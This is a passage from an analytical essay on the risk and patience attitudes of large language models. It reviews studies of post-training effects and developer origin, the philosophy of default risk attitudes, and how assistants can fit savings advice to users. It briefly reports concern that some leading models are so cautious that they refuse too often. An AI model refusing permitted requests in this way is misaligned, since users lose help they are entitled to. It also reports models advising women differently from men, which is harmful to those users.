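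The paper also reports that the caution persists when a prompt tells the model to love risk. With that prompt, the fully trained Mistral still bet nothing, while the original bet $8.76. But the version trained only on harmlessness bet $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it, so it followed the instructions more closely than the original did.

Developers can also set a risk attitude on purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training one model to have a risk-averse character raised its risk-aversion score from 0.529 to 0.951, while a version trained to seek risk scored 0.186. Buchanan and Foster likewise trained models towards a chosen attitude in their portfolio task. These experiments show that post-training can make a model cautious or bold, but not what shaped the models people already use. OpenAI's newest models are nearly risk-neutral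 in simple gambles despite their safety training, so something else must be offsetting any caution that training adds.

### Before and after post-training

Ouyang and colleagues started with a Mistral model that had already been through post-training. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, started from base models instead. They gave six models a 13-question questionnaire that financial planners use, on which higher scores mean more tolerance for risk, and repeated it with prompts that called for caution or boldness. They also had the models choose between pairs of gambles and looked for the utility formula that best predicted those choices. Random guessing would predict about half of them correctly.

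| Model | Score | Score when told to be cautious | Score when told to be bold | Choices predicted by the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 74% |
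| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 60% |

Post-training lowered the assistants' scores by only two to four points, and all six models stayed in the questionnaire's "average" category. It had a larger effect on how orderly the choices were and how much a prompt could change them. The base models' choices were harder to predict, so training text alone seems to give a model a vague attitude to risk, which post-training makes more definite.

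Training in mathematical reasoning has a clearer effect. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected value. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with this chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. For 360 Americans, the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The best evidence comes from related models. The mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 7B was far closer to expected value than the conversational version, and two versions of Olmo 3 7B differed in the same way even though they were built on the same base model.

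This seems to conflict with the poor fit of the last two models in the table. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues included pairs of gambles with equal expected values. A model that picks the gamble with the higher expected value has no rule for choosing between them, so its choices would look random whatever formula was fitted to them. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models often failed to reach a final answer.

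The effect may not extend to patience, since no calculation can determine how much a model should mind waiting. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. A consistent chooser waits more often as the extra payment grows, but most of the models, including several with extended reasoning, didn't do this.

Post-training also makes models' behaviour less human-like overall. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what individuals did in hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. For Qwen's assistants, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The experiments cover far more than risk, but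 the result is consistent with models' move towards choosing by expected value, which few people do.

### Did raters in East Africa make models resemble Tanzanians?

Erdem and Ashok found that the seven models they tested answered questions about money most like Tanzanian students, and suggest that the models learned this from the people who rated their answers. They cite *The Economist* as reporting in 2025 that many of these workers are in Africa, and *TIME* as reporting in 2023 that hundreds of Kenyans had labelled toxic text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. They add that companies can hire workers in Tanzania who speak both English and Swahili, but acknowledge that nobody can establish a causal link without access to the training data.

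The reports are weak evidence for this explanation. Marking a paragraph as hateful doesn't reveal what someone would pay for a gamble. The Kenyans worked for OpenAI, but Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek R1 gave nearly the same prices as OpenAI's models. The prices also look calculated rather than learned from any population's attitude to risk. If raters had passed on the relative impatience of sub-Saharan Africa, the models would be less patient than they are.

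Researchers could test this idea by putting the same 14 questions to an open model before post-training and after each step of it. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to format the questions as a survey form for the model to complete. If the base model already resembled Tanzanians, the raters couldn't be the cause. If the raters were the cause, the resemblance should appear when training on ratings begins, and it should include patience. If the model's answers moved to the exact expected value during reasoning training, that would suggest the cause was mathematics instead.

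Ge and colleagues tested the Olmo models on gambles after each training step and found no systematic effect from the later steps, including the one that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They suspect that the conversational and reasoning versions diverge earlier, when the model learns from example answers. The lack of effect from the later steps is some evidence against the idea that a model gets its risk attitude from raters, although developers can get such pairs from other models as well as from people. A stronger experiment would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers, with one copy using ratings from Tanzanians and the other using ratings from, say, Germans.

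### Does the developer's country matter?

Who builds a model clearly matters for its political views. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages and then judge how favourable each description was. Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights and minorities. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet and Chinese leaders, and less favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians, than American models answering in English. Models from the same country also differed. According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, Google's Gemini leans progressive and xAI's Grok leans towards conservative nationalism.

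Chinese developers have an obvious reason to control what a model writes about Hong Kong, but not its attitude to risk. Even on general values, a model's country of origin makes less difference than it does on political topics. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two values surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Using Chinese prompts or personas changed this only slightly. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found the same tendency in DeepSeek's models. However, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's answers in Chinese closely matched Chinese values, though DeepSeek's differed from them on two of the six dimensions. That study prompted each model in its "native" language, so it can't separate the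 effect of the developer from that of the language.

No study seems to have compared matched groups of Chinese, American and European models on risk or delay. Ouyang and colleagues report averages for each model, which allow a rough comparison of 12 Chinese models with 30 American ones, if modified versions of Meta's models count as American.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
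| Self-rating (0–10) | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Bet out of $10 | $5.81 | $3.71 |
| Gamble chosen (1–6) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Share in the fund (0–10) | 6.0 | 5.7 |

Only the bet differs clearly by the models' origin, and that difference may be due to their size and age instead. Models from a single developer can differ much more. Baichuan2 7B's self-descriptions were always risk-averse, while Baichuan2 13B's were always risk-loving. Europe is represented mainly by two versions of Mistral 7B, whose bets were $5.65 and $2.73.

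The kind of training a model received predicts its risk-taking better than the country where it was developed. In Ge and colleagues' results, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 behaves like the American reasoning models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while DeepSeek's conversational model behaves like GPT-4.1.

The evidence on attitudes to delay is thinner. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave a standard 27-question test of patience to Claude, Gemini and two sizes of Qwen. Claude, Gemini and the larger Qwen all had the same discount rate, at which $100 in a year is worth about $63 today. The figure was about $52 for the smaller Qwen and about $17 for the people in an earlier study. The larger Qwen was therefore closer to the American models than to the smaller Qwen.

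## Whose risk attitude should a global assistant use by default?

Training gives an assistant a default attitude to risk even if its developer never chose one. Developers can also choose the default, since further training can make the same model cautious or bold. The main options are for the assistant to be risk-neutral with everyone, be cautious with everyone, use the average attitude of people worldwide, use the average in the user's country, or assume nothing and ask.

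The choice between them depends partly on how much a wrong guess costs the user.

### What a wrong guess costs

Consider a saver who splits her money between a safe account and a fund of shares. Let m be the fund's expected yearly return above the account's interest, and σ its volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If she follows the constant relative risk aversion formula and keeps the split constant, the best share of her savings to hold in the fund is

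w* = m / (rσ²)

The economist Robert Merton published this result in 1969. With m = 5% and σ = 16%, someone with a risk coefficient r of 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0256) = 98% in shares, and someone with r = 4 should hold 49%.

Any split w is worth as much to the saver as some sure yearly return. Measured above the account's interest, this certainty-equivalent return is

C = wm − ½rσ²w²

The second term is what the risk costs her. Holding w instead of w* lowers the return by

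Loss = ½rσ²(w − w*)²

If an assistant gives the saver with r = 4 the portfolio that suits r = 2, she loses ½ × 4 × 0.0256 × 0.49², or about 1.2% a year. That is everything she could have gained from investing, so she would be just as well off with all her money in the bank. Over thirty years, the mistake is as bad for her as losing 31% of her final savings. A saver with r = 2 who gets the portfolio that suits r = 4 loses half as much, 0.6% a year out of a possible gain of 2.4%.

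| Assistant's default | Share in the fund | Yearly loss if the saver's r is 2 | Yearly loss if the saver's r is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no borrowing | 100% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| r = 2 | 98% | 0 | 1.2% |
| r = 3 | 65% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| r = 4 | 49% | 0.6% | 0 |
| r = 10 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Everything in the bank | 0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

For a mixed group, the single default with the lowest average loss is the best portfolio for someone with the group's average r. If half the savers have an r of 2 and half an r of 4, the best default is the portfolio for r = 3, with 65% in shares, which is somewhat less than the 73% halfway between their own best portfolios. Under the formula, the best default is therefore slightly cautious, because too much risk causes a larger loss than too little. Extreme caution, however, causes the largest loss in the table.

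### Risk neutrality for everyone

Risk neutrality is an extreme rule for savings. At r = 0 the formula has no finite answer, because a risk-neutral saver would borrow as much as she could to buy more shares. Yet several of the newest models are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models may be moving toward opposite extremes, with some persistently risk-neutral and others so cautious that they refuse too often.

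The best argument for risk neutrality is that a developer makes the same decision many times. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts for the individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who has to settle a hundred such cases in advance would save exactly 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue and about 150 by always choosing the riskier one. The chance that the riskier choice would save fewer people overall is under 0.5%.

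Thoma doesn't conclude that agents should always act for their designers. If they did, companies or governments would impose one attitude to risk on choices that individuals used to make for themselves and could reasonably disagree about. If agents act for their users instead, the total outcome will almost certainly be worse. Developers can't avoid the choice by saying that the agent acts for both, because acting for designers and acting for users call for different actions.

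The argument is weaker for savings than for rescues. Suppose a thousand savers with r = 2 can each put 100 into a separate investment that is equally likely to become 140 or 75. If all of them invest, their total wealth will almost certainly rise from 100,000 to about 107,500. But about half of them will end up with 75, and the investment's certainty equivalent for each saver is only 97.7. If r reflects the fact that money is worth less to people who have more of it, a designer who adds up everyone's welfare, rather than their money, should turn the investments down too. Thoma's argument applies only to what she calls "pure" risk aversion, which is caution beyond what the declining value of money explains, whereas a measured r usually reflects both this caution and the declining value of money.

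Her calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, as separate accidents are, but savers who hold the same shares lose money at the same time. If a million users own the same fund and it falls by a third, pooling their results doesn't average out the loss, so the developer faces the same gamble as each user, only a million times larger.

Risk neutrality makes more sense for small decisions that an assistant makes often for the same person. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. A hundred tosses bring in $12,500 on average, or $125 each (the paper mistakenly gives $250), and the chance of an overall loss is only about 7%. An assistant that decides every week whether to buy a refundable ticket or an extended warranty is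 in a similar position, because the gains and losses all go to one user and no single loss hurts her much.

### One cautious default for everyone

The main philosophical case for caution is in Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), which starts from the view that rational people can give different weight to the worse outcomes of a choice, even when they agree on how good and how likely each outcome is.

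In one of her examples, a person can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would just prefer it. Buchak's cautious person starts with the worst outcome, 1, and then adds each possible improvement, but gives an improvement with probability p a weight of only p². There is an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1. The start-up is therefore worth

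1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

and this person keeps the old job. On Buchak's view, neither person is making a mistake.

This leaves the question of how to choose for someone whose risk attitude is unknown. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks you should use ice, even if you would use heat on yourself. Her general rule, the Risk Principle, is to use the person's own risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

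Buchak's 2017 paper offers a justification for favouring caution, although Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak gives none. When a different choice would have turned out better, the chooser owes the other person an explanation, and Buchak argues that the explanation must be stronger if that person ends up badly off. For example, "It might have been a spasm" is a poor explanation to give someone in intense pain. No reasonable person could demand more protection than the most cautious reasonable person does, so nobody can complain if that person's attitude is the default.

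Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that people can complain about missed gains too. A client whose adviser was too timid has lost a chance at something she values, and future income is the same kind of good as past savings. Assuming that losses matter much more than missed gains is already risk-averse. They compare the choice to picking a medical test, which requires asking whether a false alarm or a missed illness does more harm.

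For savings, the formula above shows that too much risk does more harm than too little, but extreme caution is costly too. If the most cautious reasonable saver has an r of 10, Buchak's rule puts 20% of everyone's money in shares and costs the saver with r = 2 about 1.6% a year. That is more than the saver with r = 4 loses with the bold portfolio of 98% in shares. The rule protects the saver with r = 10, who would lose about 7.8% a year with the bold portfolio, but at the expense of everyone less cautious. The shoulder example makes caution look less harmful because the acquaintance gives up only some temporary relief. The rule also depends heavily on where reasonable caution ends. Buchak doesn't think anyone can draw that line precisely, though she rules out some attitudes, such as never leaving home for fear of a car accident.

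A default set at the cautious extreme can also be more cautious than any user wants. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel makes a related objection to the theory of fair distribution that Buchak builds on the Risk Principle. Nebel argues that the theory, when applied to uncertain prospects, can recommend choices that every rational individual would reject.

People don't seem to follow the Risk Principle consistently either. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people choosing for someone else were more cautious or bolder than when choosing for themselves, depending on the situation. She also describes the philosopher Hecht's argument that taking a risk for someone can be right if it's her only chance at a minimally decent life. If a user has 100 and urgently needs an operation that costs 120, for example, keeping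 her money safe guarantees that she can't pay for it. This argument matters for an assistant with many poor users, but another philosopher, Jonker, thinks choices for vulnerable people call for more caution.

The Risk Principle calls for extreme caution only when the person's attitude is unknown. Someone choosing for a stranger often can't ask about his attitude first, but an assistant is usually already talking to its user. Under Buchak's rule, the assistant should follow the user's attitude once it learns what that is. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) presented a single framework for known and unknown attitudes that connects risky choices for one person with the fair division of benefits among many.

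### The average of the whole world

If the assistant knows nothing about a user, defaulting to the world average r gives the lowest expected loss. This default also treats every nationality alike. The philosopher Scharding has proposed a similar standard for public risks, which she considers justified if a person with the population's average risk attitude would accept them.

Buchak would object that a majority can't settle the matter. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy it for a stranger, but she thinks a majority's willingness to use heat on a sore shoulder doesn't justify using it on him if a sizeable minority would refuse. Her objection seems right when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. It's less convincing for a savings plan that the user can change next month, where a small loss for a minority can be worth a large gain for everyone else.

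This rule is hard to apply because nobody has measured the number it requires. Global Preferences Survey scores don't give an r. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 from experiments with small gambles, but in the savings formula, an r of 0.5 means holding 391% of one's savings in shares, which would require borrowing nearly three times as much as one owns. Hardly anyone does this, so an r from small gambles clearly doesn't carry over to life savings, and a developer would need to survey people about savings directly.

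An average risk attitude derived from people's choices would also include their quirks. Buchak notes that the typical attitude gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. An assistant with that attitude might buy its user both overpriced insurance and lottery tickets.

### The average of the user's country

Country averages seem like an obvious improvement, since people in different countries do differ. But the improvement is small. Suppose the loss from a wrong default grows with the square of the error:

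Loss = k(a − d)²

Here a is the user's attitude, d is the default, and k converts the error into money. If the default is the world average, the average loss is k times the variance of attitudes across all users. If each country's default is its own average, only the variance within countries remains. The average loss falls by the between-country share of the variance, which is 9% for risk-taking and 13.5% for patience, or about 15% and 22% after correcting for measurement noise.

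If a world default costs the average user $50 a year, country defaults would lower that to about $45.50, or $42.50 with the corrected share. Better national surveys can't remove the remaining loss, because it comes from differences between people in the same country. The savings formula differs slightly from this simple model because the same portfolio error costs a cautious saver more, but the result should be similar.

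The same reasoning gives the value of any other fact about a user. A fact that has a correlation of c with her true risk attitude removes a fraction c² of the loss. Even with the corrected share for country, the answer to a question therefore needs a correlation of only about 0.4 to be more useful than her country, which is a low bar for a question that asks about risk attitude directly.

Anyone who accepts national averages should also explain why they wouldn't use averages for men and women. Gender, age and maths skill together predict risk-taking about as well as country does, and adding them to country would nearly double the improvement in prediction. But an assistant that used gender averages would recommend fewer shares to a woman than to a man with identical finances, because women are more cautious on average. Most people would call that stereotyping, and it's hard to see why basing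 an Austrian's advice on the national average would be better.

National averages may also misrepresent the people who use an AI assistant. In a poor country, these users are probably younger, richer and better educated than most people, and all three traits are associated with taking more risk. A default based on the national average would then be too cautious for the typical user.

Knowing a user's country helps more in places far from the world average, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. Americans, Canadians and Australians are on average 0.73 standard deviations more patient than the world average. If people within these countries vary as much as people elsewhere, switching from the world average to their own would cut their loss by about 38%. For risk-taking, the same switch would cut the loss by about 11% in sub-Saharan Africa, the region furthest from the average.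 When an assistant has to act, can't reach the user and knows only her country, that country's average is a better default than the world's.

The strongest reason to consider a user's country is still that her circumstances there affect the other numbers in the savings formula. If the only available shares have a volatility of 30% instead of 16%, the best holding at r = 2 falls from 98% to 28%. If inflation reduces the real return on bank deposits so that shares earn 8% more than the account instead of 5%, the best holding at r = 4 rises from 49% to 78%. Both changes are large, even though the saver's attitude to risk stays the same. An assistant should therefore know about the banks, inflation and taxes in a user's country, even if it assumes nothing about her attitude to risk.

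### Does a survey average have any authority?

So far, the national average risk attitude has served only as evidence of what a particular user wants. It could also matter morally, if using it showed respect for a culture instead of imposing the attitude of a developer in California.

Research on values other than risk attitudes shows how difficult it is to choose a default. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared answers to World Values Survey questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen with those of people in WEIRD countries. Three language models then judged whether each model's answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the regional charters of Southeast Asia, the Arab countries and Africa. BLOOM and Qwen matched WEIRD values less closely and gave more culturally varied answers, but their answers were also 2% to 4% more likely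 to be judged human rights violations, mostly on gender and equality. For example, some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

The study can't show that cultural variety caused the violations. It covers only five models, all now outdated, and BLOOM differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides culture. Two of the three judges were BLOOM and Qwen themselves, though human checkers agreed with 91% of the judgments. Regardless of these numbers, if most people in a country think a husband should track his wife's movements, that is no reason for an assistant to help him.

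The conflict is milder for risk, since a cautious savings plan violates nobody's rights. But a survey average reflects people's circumstances as well as their values. Where husbands control the household's money, women may avoid investments because they have never been allowed to make any. An assistant that treated their average caution as a cultural preference, and adopted it by default, would help keep them from investing.

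Survey respondents also reported only how willing they were to take risks themselves, not what they would want from an adviser. As Thoma points out, a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act on her behalf. Many people hire fund managers for roughly this reason. A national average could have some democratic authority if people had voted on how assistants should treat them, but they haven't.

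### No default

An assistant could avoid all these guesses by laying out the options and asking the user to choose. This rule has the largest potential benefit because it accounts for differences between individuals, which averages can't capture. It also lets the person who has to live with the result decide.

How much it matters if an assistant's risk attitude differs from its user's depends on what a risk attitude is. Thoma, like Clatterbuck and colleagues, illustrates this with a lucky gamble. Suppose your adviser secretly bets your retirement savings and wins, leaving you slightly richer than the safe plan would have. If caution is only your method for getting money, you have lost nothing you care about, and an assistant may use another method as long as it works. If you also value not having your savings put at risk, the bet wronged you even though it paid off. Many people would probably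 be furious with this adviser, though perhaps mostly because of the secrecy.

Clatterbuck and colleagues connect the two views to two kinds of product. One is a proxy, which represents the user and should act as she would. The other is an off-the-shelf tool. The developer sets its risk attitude and publishes its track record so that users can choose among several versions. An assistant that negotiates a salary in the user's name is closer to a proxy, while one that manages a retirement fund could reasonably be either.

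An assistant can't ask every time how much risk a user wants to take, since a user who has to approve each decision might as well make them all herself. Some users won't answer, and others don't know. Even a list of options involves some guessing, because someone has to decide what goes on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu from the American broker Charles Schwab with three portfolios, which hold 30%, 60% and 80% in shares. In market data from 1970 onwards, the portfolios' largest losses were 14%, 32% and 44%. The menu has no option to hold only shares or no shares at all.

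But a short menu would avoid most of the cost. With the returns assumed above, the saver with r = 2 would do best with the 80% portfolio and lose less than 0.1% a year compared with her ideal. The saver with r = 4 would do best with 60% and also lose less than 0.1%. Asking one question with three possible answers would therefore save the second saver over a percentage point a year compared with the bold default, provided she picks the right answer.

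An assistant that asks users about their risk attitudes still needs a default for those who don't reply, and that default can depend on the decision. One option that Clatterbuck and colleagues list for developers is a default that varies with the stakes and the subject. For small, frequent choices, the coin-toss example supports near risk neutrality. For large, rare ones, the savings formula supports moderate caution, and the assistant should prefer steps that the user can reverse once she notices them. If the user hasn't replied, the assistant might leave a year's wages in the bank for another week and ask again, since a week's delay costs almost nothing.

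### When millions of users share one default

All the calculations so far treat each user separately and take the market as given. Buchanan and Foster warn that when many delegated choices are made in one market, a model's default can affect how the whole market allocates resources.

Suppose ten million users each let the same assistant manage $10,000, for a total of $100 billion. If an update changes its default from r = 4 to r = 2, the assistant will buy about $49 billion of shares, even though no user has changed their mind. Such a change could happen unplanned, since OpenAI's models went from noticeably cautious to risk-neutral in a simple token game within a few generations.

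Human savers' mistakes partly cancel out. If ten million people each misjudge the best percentage of their savings to hold in shares by 20 points, in random directions, their total demand for shares will be almost exactly right, but if one assistant makes a 20-point mistake for all of them, total demand will be off by the full 20 points. Heavy buying also raises share prices, which lowers the return that later buyers can expect below what the advice assumed. If the extra return from shares falls from 5% to 4%, the best holding at r = 2 drops from 98% to 78%, and the advice becomes wrong even for the users it used to suit.

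People who don't use the assistant can suffer too. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare them to careful drivers in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit and driving much slower is dangerous. If bold agents bid up the prices of homes or shares, cautious people may have to take risks they dislike or stay out of the market. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies would in effect be making these decisions for millions of people, with less public oversight than an elected government has.

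A shared default need not make markets less stable if it stays fixed. If someone keeps 49% of her savings in shares and the market falls by 30%, that figure drops to about 40%, so she has to buy more shares to restore it. Millions of assistants following this rule would be buying while others were selling. The danger comes from a default that changes with the news. If a crash makes a model more cautious, all its users will get advice to sell at the same time. This could happen, since two of the reasoning models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster.

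Asking users about their attitudes would also reduce this danger, because their answers would differ and so would their portfolios. Country defaults would help less, because savers tend to buy shares in their own country, where everyone would still be following the same rule.

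## How can an assistant be fitted to the risk attitude of the person it serves?

The easiest method is to ask the user. An assistant can learn more about her attitude to risk from her answer to one question than from her country, but only if it allows for how unreliable a single answer is.

### Asking

People often answer the same question about financial risk differently the second time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses two public sets of repeated answers. In an American survey of household finances, 3,712 people chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take, first in 2007 and again in 2009. The two answers had a correlation of 0.47, and 41% of people chose a different statement. The average hardly changed, although the 2008 crash happened between the interviews. In a study in Basel and Berlin, 171 people rated their willingness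 to take financial risks from 0 to 10, twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more.

If the changes are all error, these correlations measure the answer's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real attitudes. The table shows how much an assistant's guesses improve when it uses such an answer instead of the population average for everyone, assuming the loss from a wrong guess grows with the square of the error.

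| What the assistant asks | Reliability | Loss avoided if it discounts the answer | Loss avoided if it takes the answer literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among four statements | 0.47 | 47% | −13% |
| One rating from 0 to 10 | 0.57 | 57% | 25% |
| Three equivalent questions, averaged | 0.73 | 73% | 63% |

Using the average of the user's country avoids only 9% to 15% of the loss. Asking the user even one question avoids far more, provided the assistant discounts the answer by moving it towards the average. Suppose the average rating is 4 and a user says 8. With a reliability of 0.57, the best guess at her true attitude is 4 + 0.57 × (8 − 4), or about 6.3. An assistant that took one of the four statements literally would do worse than one that never asked, as the negative number in the table shows.

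Bakshi and colleagues calculated the last row from a standard formula, assuming that each question has a reliability of 0.47. Some of the changes between interviews were probably real, so all three questions are probably a little better than the table suggests.

A short series of choices between gambles and sure payments tends to measure one person's risk attitude more noisily than a self-rating does, even though it looks more objective. Bakshi and colleagues cite reviews which found that stated attitudes are more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks. They also cite an estimate that error causes more of the variation in answers to hypothetical gambles over income than real differences in risk tolerance do.

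Choices work better than ratings when an assistant serves many countries, because they don't depend on what people mean by a 7. An assistant that uses ratings can compare a user's rating with the average in her country, which removes any national habit of giving high or low numbers. This also removes real differences between countries, but those are small compared with the differences between people. The repeated answers above come from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, so one answer from a user in Cairo could be more or less reliable than the table indicates.

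An assistant can infer a user's risk attitude from past decisions without any effort from the user, but those decisions may have had little to do with attitude. In American data from 2022, each extra point on the 0-to-10 scale goes with only 0.9 percentage points more of a household's financial assets in shares. For 100 households that Bakshi and colleagues examined, this pattern implies an average holding of 26% at the bottom of the scale and 37% at the top. Many people leave their savings wherever they first put them, and some have never been able to buy shares. A returning user's earlier answers are probably a better record of her attitude than her portfolio is. Averaging two answers raises reliability from 0.47 to about 0.64.

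### Stating the user's attitude in the prompt

Once an assistant knows a user's risk attitude, the simplest way to apply it is to state it in the prompt. Even older models respond strongly to a label. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, GPT-4o scored 11 on a broker's risk questionnaire when told to answer as a risk-averse person, 22 as risk-neutral and 39 as risk-seeking. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 had similar scores.

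A label describes a person's risk attitude only crudely, though, and examples don't seem to make the fit more exact. Wang and colleagues gave small open models up to 40 choices that followed a particular utility formula and asked them to continue in the same way. More examples didn't make the models better at matching the formula on new gambles.

Current models follow a stated risk attitude so closely that they pass its errors on to the user. Bakshi and colleagues had seven models advise 800 real households on how much to hold in stocks. They gave each model the same facts twice, once with the household's 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by an average of 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 32 to 35 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Repeating an identical prompt moved these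 four models' advice by less than 2 points. For a saver with a risk coefficient r of 3, and stocks with a volatility of 16%, holding 30 points too much or too little in stocks costs about 0.35% a year.

The models seem to treat the answer as almost exact. When Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the question are very reliable, five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly as before. They calculate that properly discounting the answer, given its reliability of 0.47, would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. They assume that the added line shows how each model would treat a perfectly known attitude. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, the factor would be only 1.1 to 1.5.

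A stated risk attitude can also outweigh everything else an assistant knows about a user. Given a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. In most of the models, risk tolerance made up 57% to 88% of the weight of the factors that predicted the portfolio, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 weighted the factors more evenly. Income matters because a user who is willing to take a risk may not be able to afford the loss. If she has no other savings, for example, she may need to keep most of her money in the bank.

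Traits that should be irrelevant, such as gender, still have some influence on the advice. According to an abstract in New Economics Papers (2026), Foltyn and Olsson asked 33 models for financial advice using prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman." The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds, and adding information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap is comparatively small, since one point on the 0-to-10 scale changed the advice by 5 to 8 points in Bakshi and colleagues' tests.

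### Warn the model or ask the user?

Bakshi and colleagues tried to fix the overreaction by warning the models that the answer is noisy. This made most of the models steadier, but it led them to give cautious users riskier advice. People who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks on average, compared with 4% without the warning. The models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio and gave more weight to age. Adding three questions about specific investments didn't clearly help either. It lowered the recommended share of stocks by 6 to 12 points without making the advice detectably steadier relative to the differences between people.

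Asking the user to confirm a surprising answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the model saw a client's earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level. When asked about the change, the client said the new answer was either a mistake or deliberate. The table shows averages for the seven models.

| What the adviser does | Shift in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, relative to advising at once |
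|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 1.00 |
| Advises at once, with a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 0.52 |
| Asks one question first | 1.9 points | 1.12 |

The warning weakens the model's response to mistakes and real changes alike, because the model has no way to tell them apart. Asking the question lets it distinguish them, but this result is a best case, since the clients were scripted to say clearly and correctly whether they had made a mistake. Real users may be unsure, or may defend an answer because they have already given it.

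If a developer wants to discount a user's answers, Bakshi and colleagues recommend doing it in ordinary software rather than in the prompt. A short program can use a fixed formula to turn the user's answers and finances into a portfolio, and the language model can then explain the result. Anyone can check the formula, and rewording the question won't change the portfolio.

### Training a model towards a target

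Training is the most expensive method, but it can set a model's risk attitude precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of b, the weight on risk in their portfolio formula. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the model's scores for the letters A and B should be at the target b, then adjusted the model to bring the actual gap closer to that. They tested the result on pairs the model hadn't seen.

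| Target attitude | Target b | b after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | −13% |
| Risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | +1.3% |

The untrained model had a b of 0.0091. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, both lie outside. The misses hardly matter in practice, since in a choice between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation, each miss is equivalent to less than a tenth of a percentage point of return.

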